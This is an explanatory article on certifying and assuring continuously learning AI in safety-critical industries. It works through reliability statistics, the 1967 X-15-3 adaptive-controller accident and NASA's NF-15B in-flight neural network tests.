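# Assurance of Continuously Learning AI in Safety-Critical Industries

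## What it means to certify a system that keeps learning

In safety certification, an independent body inspects a machine, vehicle or industrial plant and states in writing that it meets set requirements. The certificate is usually valid for years, on the assumption that what was inspected will stay much the same. Software that learns from data can break that assumption, because it may behave differently a month, or even a second, after inspection. Assurance of continuously learning AI is the part of safety engineering that deals with this problem in industries such as aviation, shipping, energy and medicine, where a failure can kill people.

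DNV (2023), a Norwegian risk management company, wrote in a press release of 31 October that mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years, whereas AI-enabled systems "change within milliseconds". It said a certificate that would normally last three to five years "could be invalidated with each collected data point". DNV was launching nine new or revised recommended practices, which are guidance documents for companies that want to use AI in critical equipment and infrastructure.

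DNV, founded in 1864 and wholly owned by a foundation, had 15,380 employees and revenue of about 35.3 billion Norwegian kroner in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its services include certification, inspection, testing and assurance, according to its *Our organization* page, and its strategy to 2030 aims in part to adapt assurance to industry's uptake of AI. DNV therefore sells the remedy for the problem it warns about, certificates that expire with each data point. That is a reason to work out how much of the warning is literally true, though it doesn't make the warning false.

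### The terms, on one machine

If too little gas flows through an offshore platform's compressor for the pressure it is working against, the flow reverses in violent pulses, called surge, which can wreck the machine. The usual protection is a recycle valve that sends gas from the outlet back to the inlet to keep the flow up. Recycling wastes energy, so the platform's owner would like the valve as close to shut as is safe. Suppose the owner installs software, trained on past measurements, that estimates how close the compressor is to surge and sets the valve accordingly.

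That software is an *AI component*, a distinct unit of software, built from models, data and algorithms, that performs one task inside a larger system. The *AI-enabled system* is the whole that contains or relies on it, here the compressor, the valve, the sensors, the pipework and the people in the control room. Both definitions follow DNV's guidance, as summarised in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*. According to that summary, a component's effects on people can be understood only at the level of the system. An estimate that is 3 per cent too optimistic may be harmless with a fast valve but do a great deal of harm with a slow one. As *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes, the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. Taking authority away from the software does not always lower the risk. If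 the component could only advise, a person would have to operate the valve, and might not react before the flow reverses.

A *failure mode* is a way that a component or system can fail to do what its users require. For example, a software component might overestimate the safety margin and hold a valve shut while the flow collapses, or the valve itself might stick. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) bases the safety assessment of an industrial plant on the probability of each of the computer's failure modes and the probability that each one leads to an accident in the rest of the plant. Inspecting the software can provide only the probabilities of the software's own failure modes.

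Some problems occur even though no part is faulty. Suppose a second compressor, running its own copy of the software, is connected to the same pipe. When one copy opens its valve, the pressure in the pipe shifts and the other copy reacts. The two machines may start to pass the load back and forth in growing swings, even though each copy does just what it did on the test bench. This is *emergent behaviour*, which arises from the interaction of parts and can't be found by examining one part alone.

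*Assurance* means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is or will be met. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation of DNV's approach, starts from this definition, which comes from the international standard ISO 15026-1. For the compressor, the claim might be that it surges less than once in a million operating hours. An *assurance case* is the structured argument that links this claim to its evidence, such as bench tests, simulations and operating logs, and to its stated assumptions. These might be that the flow meter is accurate to within 2 per cent and that the gas is no heavier than a given limit. Ranges like these make up the *operating conditions* for which the assessment holds.

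*Certification*, a narrower term, is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets set requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) adopts a definition that covers a "product, process, or service", so an inspector may certify the way a company changes its software as well as the software itself. The paper, which reviews 217 others, also explains why learned software fits existing standards badly even when it never changes. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and an assessor can check the code against them. A learning algorithm derives its rules from examples, so the specification has to cover the data and the training too.

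Learning in service adds a second difficulty. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) wrote that civil aviation certification rests on the idea that engineers specify and verify the correct behaviour completely before operation. If the behaviour is still forming during operation, engineers cannot verify it completely beforehand.

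### Four meanings of "change"

A trained model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. With its parameters fixed, the compressor's software still responds within milliseconds, opening the valve when the flow drops. A spring-loaded relief valve also changes within milliseconds, and it doesn't need a new certificate each time it opens. The certificate covers the response to every input within the operating conditions, so a new input within that range doesn't affect it.

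In *online learning*, the software changes its own parameters during operation, using the data it receives, perhaps after every reading. The same flow and pressure may produce one valve position at noon and another a minute later. The inspector examined only the starting version, which is no longer the one running.

*Retraining* also produces new parameters, but outside live operation. Engineers collect some months of data, train a new version onshore, test it and release it to the platform. Between releases the platform runs a *frozen model*, whose parameters do not change in service. Each release brings an abrupt and possibly large change, but its date is known and engineers have time to test the new version first.

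The conditions around a frozen model can also change. Dirt builds up on the compressor's blades, the field begins to yield heavier gas, or a flow meter slowly loses its calibration. Engineers use the term *drift* for changes over time in the data a model receives or in its performance on them. Ashmore and colleagues list several reasons why operating data can differ from training data: unrepresentative training data, failures in the equipment that supplies the inputs, deliberate attack, and changes in the underlying process. They consider it especially pernicious when people change their behaviour in response to the model. On the platform, a crew that has come to trust the valve might run the compressor closer to its limit than anyone did when the training data were collected.

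Only online learning fits DNV's sentence as written. A frozen model's outputs change in milliseconds, but this does not affect the certificate. Retraining can void a certificate, but only over days or months. Drift in the gas or the meter can void one at any moment, and a single reading may be the first to reveal the lapse, but it does not cause it. There is some evidence that people had self-changing software in mind. A January 2023 article on DNV's practice (World Economic Forum, 2023) describes "self-learning systems" that improve as new data arrive. Hafver's slides from two years later use retraining as their example of frequent change. In March 2026, DNV (2026) made the milder claim that one-time assurance is insufficient because AI does not operate as a fixed, predictable component. This is easier to defend because it also holds for retraining and drift.

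Systems that keep learning in operation have also been rare where certification is strictest. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, found that after five decades of research no flight controller with true learning algorithms had reached commercial use, and attributed this to the certification process. Online learning is still the case to examine first, because it shows most clearly what a safety claim depends on.

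### Three million hours without a failure

The most direct evidence that a machine is safe is a long record of running without failure. A short calculation gives the required length of that record.

Suppose failures strike at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). Now suppose the machine has run n hours without a failure, and ask how high λ could be before such a clean record became implausible. By the usual convention "implausible" means a probability below 5 per cent, so the limiting value satisfies

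e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. This is known as the rule of three, and doctors use it too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons that even if n patients have all had an operation without a serious complication, the risk of one may still be as high as 3/n.

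For the compressor's target of one surge per million hours, 3/n must equal one in a million, so n is three million hours. One compressor would take about 342 years to run that long, and a hundred identical ones in identical service would take nearly three and a half. At 99 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to 4.6 million hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same calculations for the safety levels of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. One dangerous failure per million hours is the upper limit of the range for the second of the standard's four levels. An annex to the standard uses the stricter limit of each range, which gives thirty million hours for that level.

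These figures hold only under several conditions, which Ladkin insists that assessors apply strictly. The inputs in future service must have the same distribution as those in the record. Somebody must have noticed every failure. The likelihood of failure must stay constant, and the output must depend only on the present input, not on anything the software has stored from earlier. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free operation in places with good reception would have revealed this dependence.

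Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think such calculations have no place in software. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Ladkin is more hopeful about simple protective functions that return to a known state after each use. There is little room to dispute Daniels and Tudor's point that the result applies only to the version under test, on the same hardware, and that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the old data.

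### A version that lasts ten milliseconds

If the compressor's software now learns online and adjusts its parameters 100 times a second, each version of the model is in use for 10 milliseconds. That rate is realistic for a control loop. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, describes 10 to 100 cycles a second as not unusual. If a version runs for its 10 milliseconds without failing, the rule of three bounds its failure rate at 300 per second, which is too high to be useful. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a failure-free run of any length gives even odds of surviving the same length again, which here means another 10 milliseconds. Three million hours of operation would involve about a trillion versions, each with a record of only 10 milliseconds.

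Carrying evidence from one version of a learning system to the next requires a separate argument about how far the versions can differ. For most single updates, the versions are surely similar enough for the evidence to carry over, but small changes add up. At 100 updates per second, a parameter that grows by one millionth of its value at each update will be 43 per cent larger after an hour. Similar parameters also do not guarantee similar safety. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary bug fixes. They argue that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

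One could instead test the learning algorithm together with its starting parameters, since those stay the same. Under Ladkin's conditions, if the software always restarts from the same parameters, each run from start-up to shutdown can count as one trial, learning included. But a compressor may run for months between restarts, so trials accumulate slowly, and the whole sequence of inputs in each run has to be typical of those in future runs. Ladkin judged the equivalent exercise for an operating system close to infeasible. Butler and Finelli add that if the chance of failure varies with time, testers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

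So the hours alone cannot support the claim. The claim has to be based on something that stays fixed while the parameters change, and there are several candidates.

A fixed process suits retraining. Every new version goes through the same tests and release decision, and the assurance case is an argument that this procedure catches bad versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes comparative claims for this purpose, which require the new version to be at least as safe as the old. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for the question of whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim, and its survey found little direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise lists the rules for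 how operating evidence should strengthen or overturn a claim as still to be developed. In any case, a test campaign cannot be completed in 10 milliseconds. DNV's remedy of repeating the assessment at least as often as the system changes has the same problem if its "milliseconds" are taken literally.

In online learning, the learning rule can be the part that stays fixed. Engineers may be able to prove that a rule never makes the valve unstable if it takes small enough steps and pulls the learned values back towards their starting points. This proof would cover every version of the system that the rule can produce. However, it relies on a mathematical model of the compressor, so it is only as reliable as that model is when the blades are dirty.

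Another option is to limit the model's parameters. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region of parameter settings that all satisfy a stated requirement. If an update lands outside the region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside. The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the training algorithm. Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so they use simpler shapes such as boxes. They tested the method on image and text models, and the requirement concerns average performance on the original task, estimated from a finite sample. A compressor's safety depends on rare moments, possibly in conditions the original task never included, so the method would need a different requirement before it could support the surge claim.

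Limits can also sit outside the model. Bishop argues that testing alone gives bounds too weak for the most critical software, but that a stronger claim is possible if one counts the outside measures that stop a failure from becoming an accident. For example, the compressor could have an *independent protection layer* in the form of a separate trip, a simple device with no learning in it that opens the valve fully whenever the flow falls below a set line. If the software causes a demand on the trip at most once in 1,000 hours, and the trip fails at most once in 1,000 demands, surge occurs at most once in a million hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 test demands without a failure, which engineers can run in weeks, would support the trip's figure at 95 per cent confidence.

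The software's failure rate of once in 1,000 hours is harder to support because the software keeps changing. The owner might enforce that rate by stopping all learning after a trip until an engineer has found the cause. A tighter trip line gives more protection but reduces the energy saving that justified the software, and Ashmore and colleagues count that balance among the open problems. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the two failures are independent. If the trip and the learning software read the same flow meter, one false reading can cause the software to close the valve and also keep the trip from opening it.

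## The X-15-3 accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 rocket plane broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. A faulty piece of electrical equipment had disturbed both the plane's flight controller and the instruments Adams needed to notice the problem. The three X-15s were research planes that reached as much as 6.7 times the speed of sound, and the third was the only one whose flight controller adjusted itself in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of a crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

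The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, continuously adjusted one main number, called a gain, for each of pitch, roll and yaw, using the signals it was receiving. The plane therefore re-entered the atmosphere with different gains from those it had at launch. The MH-96 was not AI in today's sense, because it had no trained model and adjusted only these three main gains, unlike the neural networks that NASA later allowed to adapt in flight.

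### How the controller found its gain

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15's rocket engine burned for about 85 seconds. The plane then coasted up almost out of the atmosphere, fell back and glided to a landing, usually about 12 minutes after release. Its tail surfaces worked by pushing against the air, so they had little effect at the top of a high flight, where there was almost no air. At high speed lower down, a small movement of the tail had a large effect.

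The MH-96 measured how fast the plane was rotating, compared this with the rate the pilot had commanded, and moved the tail to remove the difference. The *gain* is the number of degrees of tail movement for each degree per second of difference. At a gain of 0.3, for example, the MH-96 would move the tail 3 degrees to counter an unwanted pitching motion of 10 degrees per second. If the air thins until the tail has half its former effect, the gain must double to give the same response.

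The gain can't rise without limit, because every correction arrives slightly late. At a high gain, the tail is still pushing when the plane has already stopped rotating, so the plane swings past the right position. The controller's next correction is also late, and the swings grow. The *critical gain* is the threshold above which the swings grow. Because the tail can move only so fast, they eventually stop growing and settle into a steady, self-sustaining oscillation called a *limit cycle*.

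Honeywell's engineers used a small oscillation of this kind to find the right gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) and Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a paper of 1970, describe the mechanism, which ran through the same steps continuously:

1. A motor raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly.
2. A filter picked out the part of the signal near the frequency at which this oscillation was expected.
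3. A circuit converted the filtered signal into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation and compared it with a fixed reference.
4. If the oscillation was larger than the reference, the motor lowered the gain. If it was smaller, the motor raised the gain again.

The gain was therefore supposed to stay close to its critical value. As the plane descended and the tail became more effective, the oscillation would grow and the gain would fall. The controller didn't need air measurements or accurate aerodynamic data.

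Thompson and Welsh explain two ways other signals could make this mechanism set the wrong gain. Turbulence, the pilot's movements and electrical noise may all contain the frequency that the filter passes. The circuit then registers an oscillation that the gain did not cause, and lowers the gain unnecessarily. A very large, slow signal drives the electronics to their limit and hides the small, rapid oscillation, so the gain climbs past its critical value.

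Where the air was too thin for the tail to work, the plane steered with small rockets called reaction controls. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the designers also used the average gain to arm the rockets at the 90 per cent level and disarm them at 60 per cent. During development, engineers had found that a sharp movement of the pilot's stick could push the gain low enough to turn the rockets off. They filtered out most of this effect and changed the switch to tolerate brief dips. These changes did not protect the rockets from electrical noise that kept pushing the gain down for minutes.

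### The record over 65 flights

The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and the accident. It had only two persistent failures that affected its performance, each in a single axis, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed electronic components, none of which had affected a flight. In *The X-15 Airplane*, Dana (1992), a research pilot, credits the automatic blending of tail and rocket controls with the programme's altitude record of 354,000 feet. In NASA's 1971 report, a pilot judged the plane "vastly superior" to the other two X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

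In thicker air, pilots rated the fixed-gain planes about as highly as the adaptive one. Thompson and Welsh doubted that an adaptive controller was needed, since fixed gains had given satisfactory handling to beyond Mach 6. They also reported that the gain was away from its critical value more than half the time, usually without an effect the pilot could feel.

There had been warnings on earlier flights. Notes from the first flight, reproduced by Aviations Militaires, record a limit cycle in yaw at about 10 cycles per second, which led to a switch to fixed gain in that axis. According to NASA, the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and the pitch axis, with its gain far above critical, was using all of their available movement, which left none for roll.

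The first 64 flights without a loss were weak evidence of safety. The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about one in 21 on the chance of losing the plane on each flight. That bound assumes the next flight would resemble the earlier ones, but the 65th carried a new piece of equipment.

### Four minutes and 47 seconds

The new equipment, a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip, had not operated on a high-altitude flight before. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the probe's motor drive began to arc exactly one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, and the sparking disturbed the plane's electrical system for the next 2 minutes and 46 seconds.

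The disturbance put noise in all the data that the plane was transmitting to the ground, and set off warning lights for the instruments and for the computer that supplied the pilot's inertial data. It also reached the MH-96, which was supposed to be isolated from such disturbances, where the noise repeatedly pushed the gains down and slowed their recovery. On the way up to 261,000 feet, the reduced gains disarmed the steering rockets. Lower in the atmosphere, the reduction would hardly have mattered, because the plane handled acceptably there even at minimum gain.

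Adams had no cockpit indicator showing that the rockets were off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets were unavailable for most of the flight above the atmosphere but happened to rearm just before each planned manoeuvre, so the plane responded when he tested it. The noise also disconnected the pitch and roll actuators at one point, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds.

The pilot's main attitude instrument had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He switched to the precision mode 87 seconds after release, with the warning lights still on. While he rocked the wings for an experiment, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Shortly after the top of the climb, he took hold of a second stick, on his left, which controlled the rockets directly. Barshi and colleagues think he then read the instrument as if it were in its normal mode. His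 corrections turned the nose further from the direction of flight. The automatic rockets would have resisted this if they had been armed.

At about 240,000 feet the plane was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at around five times the speed of sound. A circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope treated the fast rotation as a fault and cut off yaw damping, again without any indication to the pilot. Adams held the controls against the spin, and the plane came out of it at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees.

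By then the gains had reached their maximum, because the rapid rotation and the pilot's large commands had hidden the small oscillation that should have kept them down. As the plane fell into thicker air, the pitch gain needed to drop quickly, but a limit cycle set in, and its large signals kept the gain changer from lowering the gain. The tail swung back and forth through 20 degrees at its top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Because the tail could move no faster, Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll. The forces on the plane broke it apart 17 seconds after the limit cycle began.

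### Two reconstructions

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, asked what would have happened with a modern adaptive controller. They simulated the plane and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and spun. The gain went into a limit cycle. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive and the plane never recovered from the spin.

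They then replaced the MH-96 with their own controller. Its conventional part, tuned at ten points along the planned path, provides the baseline control. A reference model calculates how a plane without faults would respond, and the adaptive part adjusts its parameters according to the gap between that response and the real one. If a tail surface is already at its limit, the controller calculates how much of the gap is due to the limit and excludes that part, so that it doesn't keep adapting to an error it can't correct. Another term keeps the parameters within a bound. This design has a mathematical proof of stability, which the MH-96 never had. In the simulation, the new controller completed the flight despite the same 80 per cent loss, although the surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

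The paper concludes from this that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe and "without incident". That is too strong, because Dana describes two crash landings that followed engine failures, which no flight controller could have prevented. The simulation also omits the steering rockets and replaces the pilot with an automatic routine that follows the planned altitude and speed, so it cannot reproduce a pilot misreading a display. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption that does not appear in Thompson and Welsh's account, which describes noise pushing the gains down. Dydek and colleagues wrote that no recorded flight data were available and worked from the radio transcript, though Thompson and Welsh had published traces from the flight in 1970. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010),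 is more cautious and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the agency's internal body for independent technical reviews, reopened the case in 2014. One reason was that the adaptive control planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrowed ideas from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. Jeb Orr, a control engineer, was the technical lead. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96, and also examined the electrical power, the instruments and the pilot's decisions.

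The two groups agree that the MH-96 went into a limit cycle at the end, but disagree about how much of the accident that explains. Dydek and colleagues argue that the crash exposed the lack of a stability proof, and that a controller with one would have prevented it. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the arcing probe. They say the latent cause was management's failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and the proximate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot. They count the MH-96's tendency to oscillate at high gain as one of several contributing factors, even though the oscillation finally destroyed the plane. They think Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, as he was supposed to.

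The second account fits the evidence better because it explains how the plane came to be flying sideways before the final oscillation started. But the adaptive gain did harm twice, first by falling too low and disarming the rockets, and then by staying too high in the dive. A controller that allowed for the limits of the tail might well have prevented the second harm. The stability proof does not cover the first, which came from using the gain as a switch for other equipment, or the case of a pilot steering by a display he has misread. Thompson and Welsh reached a similar position in 1970. They neither blamed the adaptive feature alone nor absolved it, and noted that it had functioned as designed.

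### What a test of the controller would have missed

An engineer testing the MH-96 on a bench, with clean power and correct signals, would have found that it met its specification, as it did in seven acceptance flights. An engineer who thought to apply large commands at maximum gain could also have found the limit cycle. But such a test could not have revealed that a motor in a wingtip pod would disarm the steering rockets and cast doubt on the pilot's inertial data.

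NASA tested much more than the controller. Its ground simulator joined the real electronics to a full-size cockpit, cables, actuators and simulated control surfaces, and it exposed several faults that earlier studies had missed. But the probe did not count as "flight critical", so it could be installed without testing in flight-like conditions. That classification correctly reflected the probe's purpose, but not its electrical connection to the rest of the plane. To find how the probe could disturb other systems, engineers have to start from the whole aircraft and ask what each shared supply or signal can affect, as in a systematic hazard analysis.

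Ground control could also have prevented the accident. One controller noticed that the altitude and speed transmitted by the plane disagreed with radar, which did not depend on the plane's electrical system. Another reported that Adams seemed to be having a control problem. Ground control acknowledged his report of the warning lights, but told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he announced the spin. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission in response to the clear signs of malfunction. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the control room had no display of the plane's heading and that the accident board recommended installing one. Orr told NASA (2015) that when things don't behave as expected, a team has to be willing to stand down and understand the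 risk before it continues flying.

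## The neural network that learned in flight on NASA's NF-15B

In 2006, NASA test pilots flew the NF-15B, a heavily modified two-seat F-15, with a neural network that continued learning in flight. The flights were part of the Intelligent Flight Control System project. The network adjusted 23 parameters, called weights, compared with the three main gains that the X-15's MH-96 had adjusted. It could also create links between pitch and roll that the aircraft's basic controller lacked.

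The project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without anyone telling the controller what had broken. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, a group that includes the project's two pilots, write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that crews have landed severely damaged aircraft before, usually through great skill and luck. They hoped an adaptive controller would reduce the need for both.

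The NF-15B had small wings, called canards, ahead of its main wings. Four redundant channels of flight computers controlled it, with no mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces. The network ran on a separate research computer with no backup and sent corrections to the flight computers, which held the conventional controller and the safety limits.

### From the stick to the learned correction

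Suppose the pilot moves the stick sideways to roll at 20 degrees per second. A reference model first calculates the desired response, as in the controller that Dydek and colleagues later simulated for the X-15. In roll, this response is a smooth approach to the requested rate. If the model's time constant were a quarter of a second, for example, the desired roll rate would reach 63 per cent of the requested rate in that time.

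The next stage, *dynamic inversion*, uses simplified equations of motion to calculate the control surface positions that should produce the desired motion. Engineers normally use such equations in the other direction, to predict how an aircraft will move when its control surfaces are in given positions.

The aircraft never responds exactly as the equations predict, and a damaged one may respond very differently. A conventional feedback controller therefore measures the error, the gap between the reference model's response and the aircraft's. It adds a correction based on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

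The network then adds a correction of its own, which it learns from errors that persist. There was one network each for pitch, roll and yaw. The original design multiplied inputs together, but NASA removed these products to limit the number of weights and make the effect of each input easier to analyse. What remained was a weighted sum:

U = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + …

Here U is the correction, the B's are inputs such as the angle of attack or a commanded acceleration, and the W's are the weights. With its weights fixed, this would be an ordinary linear controller. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the rule that changed the weights:

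dW/dt = −G (Z·B + L·|Z|·W)

Z is the learning signal, which combines the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. If Z is zero, the weights don't change. Because Z is multiplied by B, the weights whose inputs were large when the error occurred change the most. G, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning, and the minus sign sets its direction.

The term with L pulls each weight back towards zero, and pulls harder as the weight grows. If the input is steady and the error never goes away, the two terms balance when the weight reaches a size of B/L. For example, with an input of 1 and an L of 0.5, the weight stops growing at a size of 2.

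The software ran in steps of 12.5 milliseconds, so one set of weights might last only that long, close to the 10 milliseconds of the imagined compressor. In practice the weights often did not change, because the engineers had added *dead zones*, thresholds below which an error caused no learning. They set these at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft in the simulator. They also put fixed limits on the size of each weight.

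Unlike the MH-96, this design had a stability proof, which guaranteed that the error and the weights would stay within bounds. The proof did not guarantee good handling, because an oscillation can stay within those bounds and still give a pilot serious trouble.

### Failure modes and safeguards

According to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), the team's main concern was that a fault in the research computer could send a control surface to its limit at full speed, which engineers call a *hardover*. The project's reports also discuss several ways a working network could learn the wrong thing.

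| Failure mode | How the team examined it | What contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardover from the research computer | Faults injected in simulation | Floating limiter, then reversion to the conventional controller |
| Excessive load on the airframe | Loads model in simulation, load sensors in flight | A ceiling on predicted loads for every test condition |
| Learning from a bad sensor | Piloted simulation with system faults | Choice of four sources for the sideslip signal |
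| Weights that grow too large | Simulation and flight records | The L term, weight limits and dead zones |
| Abrupt pilot commands | Piloted simulation, sharp stick movements in flight | Weight limits and, later, slower learning during large commands |
| Oscillation involving the pilot | Piloted simulation, formation flying, gunsight tracking | Wide spacing between aircraft, switches to disengage the network |
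| Vibration of the structure | Simulation, sharp taps on the controls in flight | Lower gains in the basic controller |

The flight computers switched the network off whenever the aircraft left a set range of speeds, altitudes, angles and accelerations. In simulation, this monitor acted too late for a pitch hardover. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

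The engineers therefore added a *floating limiter*, which put a moving window around each network command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. The window followed the command slowly, so a command that kept going in one direction soon reached the window's edge. There the limiter slowed it, signalled the network to stop learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. With this limiter, the simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

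To protect the airframe, the engineers simulated each manoeuvre many times, injecting the hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They flew a condition only if every run stayed within 80 per cent of the load the structure was designed for, or if further runs with a pilot's recorded stick movements did. They had hoped to run the loads model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory, and Bomben and colleagues concluded that it would not have been accurate enough either.

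The software also had to behave on the aircraft as it did during design. Engineers ran the same test case on the design model, on the program code generated from it, and on the flight hardware connected to a simulated aircraft. For the 2006 flights, Boeing also ran a simulation with the real flight control computers and a cockpit, and injected failures into them.

The safeguards against bad sensors look weakest. A lopsided aircraft needs a large, gradual change of command to fly straight, so the floating limiter had to allow such changes. A sensor that slowly went wrong could produce the same kind of command, and then only the outer limits on the command and the aircraft's motion would stop it. The engineers doubted the quality of the sideslip signal, so they let the pilot choose its source. Ordinary sensor noise did not upset the learning in flight, but a steady false reading is a harder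 test. The fault tests that Larson and colleagues describe in detail are all hardovers.

The floating limiter also relied on information that would be missing in a real emergency. It had to be tight before a failure, looser for three seconds while the aircraft settled, then different again. The engineers tuned it separately for each type and size of failure, and the flight computer had the right settings because the pilot had chosen the failure from a menu. Bomben and colleagues make a related criticism of the network, writing that the amount of tuning it needed contradicted the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures.

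### The frozen tail

The stabilators are the two moving halves of an F-15's horizontal tail. They move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help it roll. If the left one jams, pulling the stick back moves only the right one, so the aircraft gets half the pitching force it should and also rolls. In flight, the NF-15B with this failure rolled more than it pitched in response to a pitch command.

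Software simulated the jam by holding the left stabilator still, either at its trim position (the setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Two pilots, A and B, flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. They moved out of position, returned, and tried to hold a precise alignment. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst, and ratings of 1 to 3 mean that the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. With no failure, both pilots gave the precise part of the task a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report the ratings with the failure:

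| Left stabilator | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The project's goal was to improve handling by a whole level, for example from "needs improvement" to "satisfactory". For pilot B, adaptation made handling worse. He ran into a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. Pilot A did noticeably better. On one flight he said he no longer felt the coupling between pitch and roll, and the data showed that the network had cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent.

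Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by taking the weights recorded in flight, fixing them in a mathematical model and varying them one at a time. Most of the trouble came from a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command. Setting it to zero gave a normal roll response but brought back much of the coupling that the network was supposed to remove. Raising a different weight, in the roll network, from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 worked better, giving a proper roll response in the model with no apparent drawback.

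A dead zone prevented the network from making this change. The roll errors stayed below the learning threshold even while the aircraft was oscillating in roll. The engineers had chosen that threshold to stop the network from adapting to a healthy aircraft, but it also stopped the network from correcting a fault in a damaged one. A smaller dead zone would have helped here but might have made the network too sensitive in other situations.

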